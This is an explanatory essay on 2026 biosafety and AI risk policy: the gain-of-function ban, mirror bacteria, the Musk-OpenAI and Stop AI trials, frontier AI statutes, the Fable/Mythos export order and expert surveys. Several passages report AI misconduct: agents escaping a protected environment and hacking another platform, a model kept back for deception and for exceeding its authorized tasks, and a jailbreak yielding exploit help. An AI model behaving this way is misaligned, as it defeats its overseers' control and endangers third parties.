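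Purely computational work is also allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist may use software to design a new organism, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. Allowing computational work avoids restricting a large field of research for the sake of a few dangerous designs, but someone whose laboratory receives no federal money can copy a design. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor biological uses of artificial intelligence. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that technology executives and scientists had recently urged lawmakers to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening could catch some people who copy a design when they try to turn it into physical material.

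The ban would not prevent an accident with an unaltered natural virus. NIH dealt with part of that risk separately in October, when it revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers considered the restriction at odds with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

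### Mirror life: a warning before the organism exists

A footnote to the first outcome adds the creation of "mirror organisms" to the ban. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

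In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward creating mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognize and destroy microbes partly through molecules that fit together by shape, and many of those molecules would not fit a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might also be unable to infect or digest it. It could therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and persist in the environment.

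The same mismatch might limit its growth, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness and that engineers could modify the bacterium to use others. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try to make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They still supported work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

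Making a living mirror bacterium to test the warning would create the danger, but scientists can test parts of the argument without making one, for instance by measuring how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. Stopping now would also give up less than stopping a finished collider, since no laboratory is close to succeeding. Huxiu reported that some scientists nevertheless consider a ban premature and that no government had passed a law against the work. The US policy does not define a mirror organism, so it is unclear how far a federally funded laboratory could go in assembling the parts of one.

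### The case for the ban

When Trump signed the executive order, Bhattacharya rejected the main justification for the experiments, saying that the research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one through an accident. He announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calling it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. If the benefits are as small as he believes, even a slight chance of a pandemic is a good reason to stop. But GAO found that the experiments had advanced scientific knowledge, which suggests that they have some value.

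Ebright argued in 2025 that a ban limited to China and other countries of concern would be a "tragic error", because the same experiment could kill tens of millions of people if it went wrong in the United States. His argument supports a rule based on what an experiment might produce, and the government adopted such a rule. A ban also limits the discretion of agencies that want to fund a project. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones.

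### The critics' case

Few outside experts found the standard clear. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, said officials might apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Experts had already called the executive order's wording vague and overly broad in May 2025, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted, but the new policy kept the order's seven outcomes almost unchanged.

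The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM represents scientists who could lose funding, but the suspended tuberculosis projects support its concern that the definition is too broad. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but some experiments may be too dangerous to justify even a small chance of escape.

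Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The text does not support that reading, since it explicitly permits developing essential medical products. Her practical objection is stronger. Scientists often run an experiment because they do not know what will happen, yet the policy requires them to classify the result in advance and can penalize them for failing to recognize a dangerous one.

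### Whether the new system exists yet

The policy gives agencies 90 days from its issuance to establish the review board. Counted from July 20, the deadline was October 18, 2026. Huxiu counts from the public release and gives October 26. Galen Cobb (2026) also counts from the release in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.

The policy gives conflicting deadlines for the agencies' guidance. Its introduction allows 180 days, until January 16, 2027, while its implementation section allows 120 days, until November 17, 2026. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter period. Universities have 180 days to set up their own committees.

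By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the board had begun work or that NIH had issued its guidance. The suspensions remain in force until both are in place, so the projects NIH paused in the summer of 2025 have waited well over a year for a decision on whether they are dangerous.

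## AI extinction risk in two California trials

In 2026 two California juries heard testimony about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but neither had to decide whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In Oakland, a federal jury considered Elon Musk's complaint that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had betrayed its origins as a charity. In San Francisco, a state jury tried Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had helped blockade OpenAI's offices. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about advanced AI, testified as an expert in both trials.

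### Why Musk called Russell

Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that chief executive Sam Altman and others had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company before the trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she considered it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed. The order Musk wanted would not have stopped OpenAI from developing AI.

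Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyers argued OpenAI had failed to put safety first, as its founding charter required. Russell could explain why that commitment mattered and why a company competing for profit might abandon it.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" whose views were speculative and alarmist. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of a double standard. The group pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A company can take a risk seriously and still object to weak evidence about it, but that does not explain why OpenAI called Russell's views alarmist.

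At a hearing on March 13, 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk to humanity's existence at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, according to Local News Matters. If the risk were the same every year, the total over the decade would be between

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent, and 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26 percent.

The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had not quantified the risk himself. He had cited industry leaders' estimates to support his view that a risk existed.

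### Relevance, reliability and prejudice

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on March 25 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell had offered four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more progress in understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social effects.
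3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at almost any mental task, despite the risks.
4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic.

The judge admitted the first three and excluded the fourth. The table separates the legal grounds, which are easy to confuse.

| Ground | OpenAI's objection | The judge's answer |
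|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Russell had not assessed OpenAI's own safety practices | His opinions could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI broke its charitable commitments |
| Reliability | The third opinion rested on his "say-so", and the fourth on other people's unsourced figures | His experience and evidence of huge investments supported the third, but an expert may not simply pass on hearsay |
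| Unfair prejudice | Talk of AI risk would turn jurors against OpenAI | General testimony about risk was fair because Musk had his own AI company, but unsupported odds of extinction were not |

The judge excluded the fourth opinion because of the probabilities in it. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own, so OpenAI could not question him effectively about how they were calculated. She found Russell qualified to discuss AI's risks, and she did not find that extinction was impossible or that the subject was unscientific.

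That was a good reason to exclude the numbers, but the fourth opinion contained none. Russell could have explained how AI might cause a catastrophe without saying how likely it was. Gonzalez Rogers found the opinion unfairly prejudicial only "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities", but she excluded all of it.

If Russell had calculated the risk himself, he would have avoided the hearsay problem but still lacked data. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby could base their estimate for flu laboratories on recorded infections. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems that might have caused extinction, so any figure depends heavily on judgment.

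### The ruling of April 30 and the verdict

Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, tried again on April 30, shortly before Russell was due to testify. He told the judge that "we all could die" because of AI and that experts around the world agreed. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers still refused to let Russell discuss extinction or catastrophe. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. She also found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks.

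She now relied mainly on the scope of the case, which was a stronger reason than those in the written order. Whether OpenAI had broken a promise to put safety first did not depend on how dangerous AI was. Evidence about extinction would therefore have done little to help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments, but it might have influenced them a great deal.

Russell testified on May 4. He described discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who developed psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* noted that this warning did not show that OpenAI had breached a particular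 founding commitment.

The jury had already heard about extinction from Musk, who said he had wanted a charitable AI laboratory because AI might cure every disease but "could also kill everyone". A witness can describe a fear to explain his motives even if he could not testify as an expert that the fear is justified. Jurors therefore heard the most alarming claim from a businessman with a financial interest in the case, not from a scientist whom OpenAI's lawyers could have questioned about the evidence.

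On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued after a three-year time limit had expired. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the claims were dismissed for being filed too late, the excluded testimony probably would not have changed the outcome.

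### The blockade of OpenAI

Kaufmyn belongs to Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on developing AI because its members think AI will probably lead to human extinction. On February 22, 2025, protesters chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. When they refused to move, officers issued citations and cut the chains.

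One of the protesters, Guido Reichstadter, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to make the same argument in court. She subpoenaed Altman, apparently to question him about AI's dangers, but Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that the court quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn still hoped to call him if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

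### What the necessity defence requires

The necessity defence excuses a crime that someone commits to prevent a greater harm. In California the defendant must prove every element, but need only show that each is more likely true than not. The table shows how the elements in the state's standard jury instruction apply to a blockade over AI.

| What the defendant must prove | How hard it is to prove |
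|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Hard, because nobody knows when the disaster would happen |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Hard, because she could protest, lobby or support a lawsuit |
| She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Easy, if jurors accept that extinction is a real danger |
| She believed the act was necessary | Fairly easy for a committed activist |
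| A reasonable person would have believed so too | Hard, because the blockade also had to seem likely to help |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Easy |

Expected loss shows why the law cannot simply weigh the harms against each other. With eight billion people alive, an extinction risk of 1 percent a year is equivalent to

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 220,000 expected deaths a day.

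If locking a door removed even one minute of that risk, it would prevent about 150 expected deaths, a far greater harm than trespassing. The same reasoning would excuse almost any crime against an AI company. The necessity defense prevents this by also requiring an emergency, no legal alternative, and a reasonable belief that the act will work.

The case for the blockade was weak on all three points. It took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, and a short delay at one company might only have postponed the danger or let a competitor get ahead. Police had also offered the protesters a lawful place to continue a few feet away. Russell's testimony could help persuade jurors that a reasonable person would fear AI, but it could not show that chaining the door would make anyone safer.

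### The verdict and the sentence

In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of all four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. She began her sentence on August 14 and is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026).

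Public accounts of the trial do not make clear whether Begert told the jurors that they could acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that they considered the defence. Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony. But jurors could have believed everything he said and still convicted her, for instance because they thought she had legal alternatives.

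### How climate and animal-rights protesters have fared

Climate protesters have tried the same defence with mixed results. In 2016 Annette Klapstein and Emily Johnston shut the valves on two oil pipelines in Minnesota. The trial judge agreed to let them argue necessity, and an appeals court left his ruling in place. But in 2018, before they presented their defence, he acquitted them because prosecutors had not proved that they damaged the pipelines. The jury therefore never decided whether climate change justified shutting the valves.

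A Washington State judge let five protesters who had blocked an oil train in 2014 present evidence of necessity, including expert testimony. The judge then refused to let the jury consider the defence because the protesters had not shown that they lacked reasonable legal alternatives. The jury convicted them of trespassing but acquitted them of obstructing the train. So Russell's appearance at Kaufmyn's trial does not by itself prove that the jury there could consider necessity. The Washington case also suggests that stronger evidence of danger would not necessarily have helped Kaufmyn, because the protesters lost on the question of alternatives even though climate change was already doing measurable damage.

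California judges have also been skeptical of the necessity defence in animal-rights cases. In a court transcript published by the Nonhuman Rights Project, *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025), a trial judge holds that necessity does not cover a risk of harm to animals. That objection would not apply to a threat to people. A state appeals court rejected necessity in another case, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. But it said the activist should have been allowed to tell jurors that he honestly, though wrongly, believed the law permitted his trespass, because one of the charges required an intent to interfere with a business. Kaufmyn also faced a charge requiring such intent. An AI protester could make this argument without proving that AI is dangerous, but would need evidence of a sincere mistake about the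 law. The animal-rights activist had consulted a law professor and a former prosecutor beforehand.

### The suit to stop frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to freeze development of the most advanced AI models, something Stop AI had been unable to achieve. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the groups call unlawful include building AGI and letting AI systems improve themselves. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

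These plaintiffs rely on warnings by the people they are suing, whereas the laboratories in the collider cases denied any danger. The plaintiffs cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper that discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

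This avoids part of the problem that Musk's lawyers had, because courts generally admit a party's own statements against it even if they would otherwise be hearsay. The statements are still weak evidence of how likely extinction is, because Amodei's figure also covers outcomes short of extinction and an executive's statement against his interest can still be a guess. They are better evidence that the companies knew of a serious risk.

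The groups also describe harm that has already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Such incidents support the claim that developers cannot reliably control their systems, but they do not show that a loss of control would kill everyone, which is the hardest part of the case to prove.

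Because the suit is in a state court, the federal rules on standing that defeated Walter Wagner's collider case do not apply directly. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's highest court ruled in 2023 that an advocacy group can meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert resources to respond to the practice. A practice is normally "unlawful" under the statute only if it violates some other law, so a judge could rule against the companies over hacking without deciding whether AI might cause extinction. Such a ruling would make a freeze on all advanced development harder to justify. An order against these five developers would leave others free to continue, though it would have more effect than an American order about a collider in Geneva.

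California's own lawsuit against OpenAI, also from November, concerns past events. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings before the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The state could prove these allegations with ordinary evidence, without estimating the chance of a future disaster.

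In September, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The nonprofits' suit does not conflict with this one, because companies that stop under a court order have not made an agreement with their competitors.

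## AI catastrophe in statutes and release decisions

Neither the juries in Oakland and San Francisco nor the lawmakers who wrote AI statutes had to decide whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on "catastrophic risk" from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a broader category called "systemic risk". All four laws require developers to study these risks, but none states how likely they are.

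### How the laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws. A year earlier, the legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that SB 53 does not include. In the act's opening findings, legislators wrote only that advances in AI "could pose potential catastrophic risk" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

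SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
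3. evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different term, but the state adopted California's definition when it amended the act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, whose definitions and thresholds are close to those in the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

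The laws set a low bar for a catastrophe, at fifty deaths. They apply the same test of likelihood, "foreseeable and material", to extinction, which would kill about 160 million times as many people. Suppose a regulator treated only risks above one in 1,000 as material. It would count a one-in-500 chance of an accident that killed 60 people, with an expected loss of 0.12 deaths, but not a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, with an expected loss of 8,000 deaths. The German constitutional judges avoided this result by tolerating a lower probability when the possible harm was greater.

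A low threshold has a practical advantage, because a company can picture a cyberattack that kills 60 people and test for the abilities it would require. The limit to a "single incident" is harder to defend, because if people lost control of AI systems gradually over several years, perhaps no single event would meet the definition.

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a systemic risk. The risk must come from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and have a significant impact on the European market, either because the model is so widely used or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the code describes as people "losing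 the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". All but harmful manipulation resemble risks on the American list.

### What developers must show, and to whom

The table compares the duties of the largest developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | No figure |
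| Evidence required | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, risk summaries for the state | Much the same | Much the same, plus an audit report | Model evaluations and a risk assessment |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Independent audit every year from 2028 | The European Commission can evaluate a model; the code usually calls for outside evaluators |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
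| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model because it is dangerous | None | None | None | The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

The Illinois audit is the main American innovation, but the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily. The statute gives Illinois no power to decide which models are good or bad. Akerman, a law firm, compares it to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves investors to judge them.

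European regulators have more power. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand extra safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, and to fine a company that refuses. That standard resembles the duty of substantiation that German judges imposed on the woman who challenged CERN, but the Commission can order a company to hand over documents and give it access to the model, and she had no such powers. Companies that sign the code still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they are the first to decide how much residual risk everyone else must bear.

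The reporting duties may prove more useful than the definitions. New York counts it as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Over time, such reports could give AI something like the accident record that exists for biological laboratories. In California, by contrast, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that legislators drafting SB 53 had narrowed some categories of incident to cases that caused harm.

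### The order that took two models offline

The US government had no statute that let it block a dangerous AI model, but in June 2026 it found another way to do so. Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, he pointed out that the public still did not know which models the system covered or who had seen its rules.

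Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

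In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users could do with them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation he cited concerns particular countries, whereas his order covered foreigners from every country. The essay also questions whether letting someone send questions to a model counts as an export, because the user never receives the model.

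Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same demonstration.

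If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Gryphon Scientific made the same kind of comparison between altered and natural viruses, and it is the right one for judging whether a particular release adds danger. However, the tests covered only the behavior in one report. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

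The government never published a reply. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed such evaluations to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that no other agency had reviewed the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, but Anthropic is the only public source for it. Two days before the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told its model evaluators to stop publishing their findings.

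Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on June 26 and withdrew them on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the filter had removed a real danger, the government had overestimated the danger, or the promises had persuaded the government to lift the restrictions.

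Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Others suspected a grudge, since Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The best defense of the order is that an interruption of less than three weeks was reversible, while the theft of a capability might not have been. An emergency can justify acting briefly on thin evidence, but it does not explain why the government kept its reasons secret after the emergency ended.

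### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed a milder executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly stated that it did not create a license requirement.

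Officials finished the AI evaluation framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). After the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued, the government released 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*) found that the records revealed very little. By early November, officials had declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

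The framework seems narrower than any of the four laws. The executive order mentions only cyber capabilities, so the tests need not cover biological weapons or loss of control. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run.

It is also unclear whether the framework is voluntary. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release it broadly. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner cites this as a sign that companies had learned from Anthropic's experience. Kessler's testimony is stronger evidence because he was the official in charge. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate,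 Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help companies train for it or show attackers what to look for. But the government could keep the test questions classified and still publish who decides, how a company can appeal and what happens if it refuses. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of secret security information in the Diablo Canyon case.

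### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI, on its own initiative, stopped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had been more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

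Holding back a flagship model is expensive, so the decision is fairly good evidence that OpenAI found something it did not like. It is poor evidence of how dangerous the model was, because a company might delay a model for a lesser problem, such as deceiving users about unfinished work, without thinking that the model could kill anyone.

California law did little to help outsiders find out. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that a company must publish a report before it makes a new frontier model available to others. A company that keeps a model internal does not have to publish this report, although it must still send the state summaries of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public is therefore entitled to more information about a model released after passing its safety tests than about one kept internal after failing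 them. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Whether concern is still a minority view

AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe, but those who take it seriously are no longer a small minority of experts. The largest body of evidence is an October 2023 survey of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey received 2,778 responses from about 18,500 working email addresses, a response rate of 15 percent. Respondents received randomly assigned versions of the question about extinction.

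| What the respondents had to estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The higher estimate for the narrower question shows how easily wording can double an estimate for which nobody has data. Across the three versions of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. Yet 68 percent of those surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

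The low response rate may have biased the results, because worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. If every researcher who did not respond would have given less than 10 percent, the share giving 10 percent or more would fall to between 6 and 8 percent. That is very unlikely, but the survey cannot rule it out.

Estimates of the risk also depend on who counts as an expert. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. Specialists in AI risk gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent. The specialists knew more about AI, but the superforecasters had better forecasting records. Those records covered questions that could be checked within a few years, and neither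 group had any record of predicting extinction.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources and avoid being shut down. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. These experts may have dismissed arguments they did not know, or people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to read the arguments.

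These three surveys suggest that most AI researchers who respond consider a catastrophe possible enough to deserve attention, but only a minority consider it likely. The surveys predate the releases and incidents of 2026, which may have changed researchers' views in either direction.

### The argument about slowing down

By 2026 some of the strongest warnings were coming from inside AI companies. In July more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

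*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that the government require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and have the power to block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant for when AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them. Amodei opposes a general pause.

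David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. But the proposed wait would hold back the leading laboratories most, because they are building much stronger models. An interested party can also be right about a danger, so the charge of self-interest is a reason to have somebody else write the rules but doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

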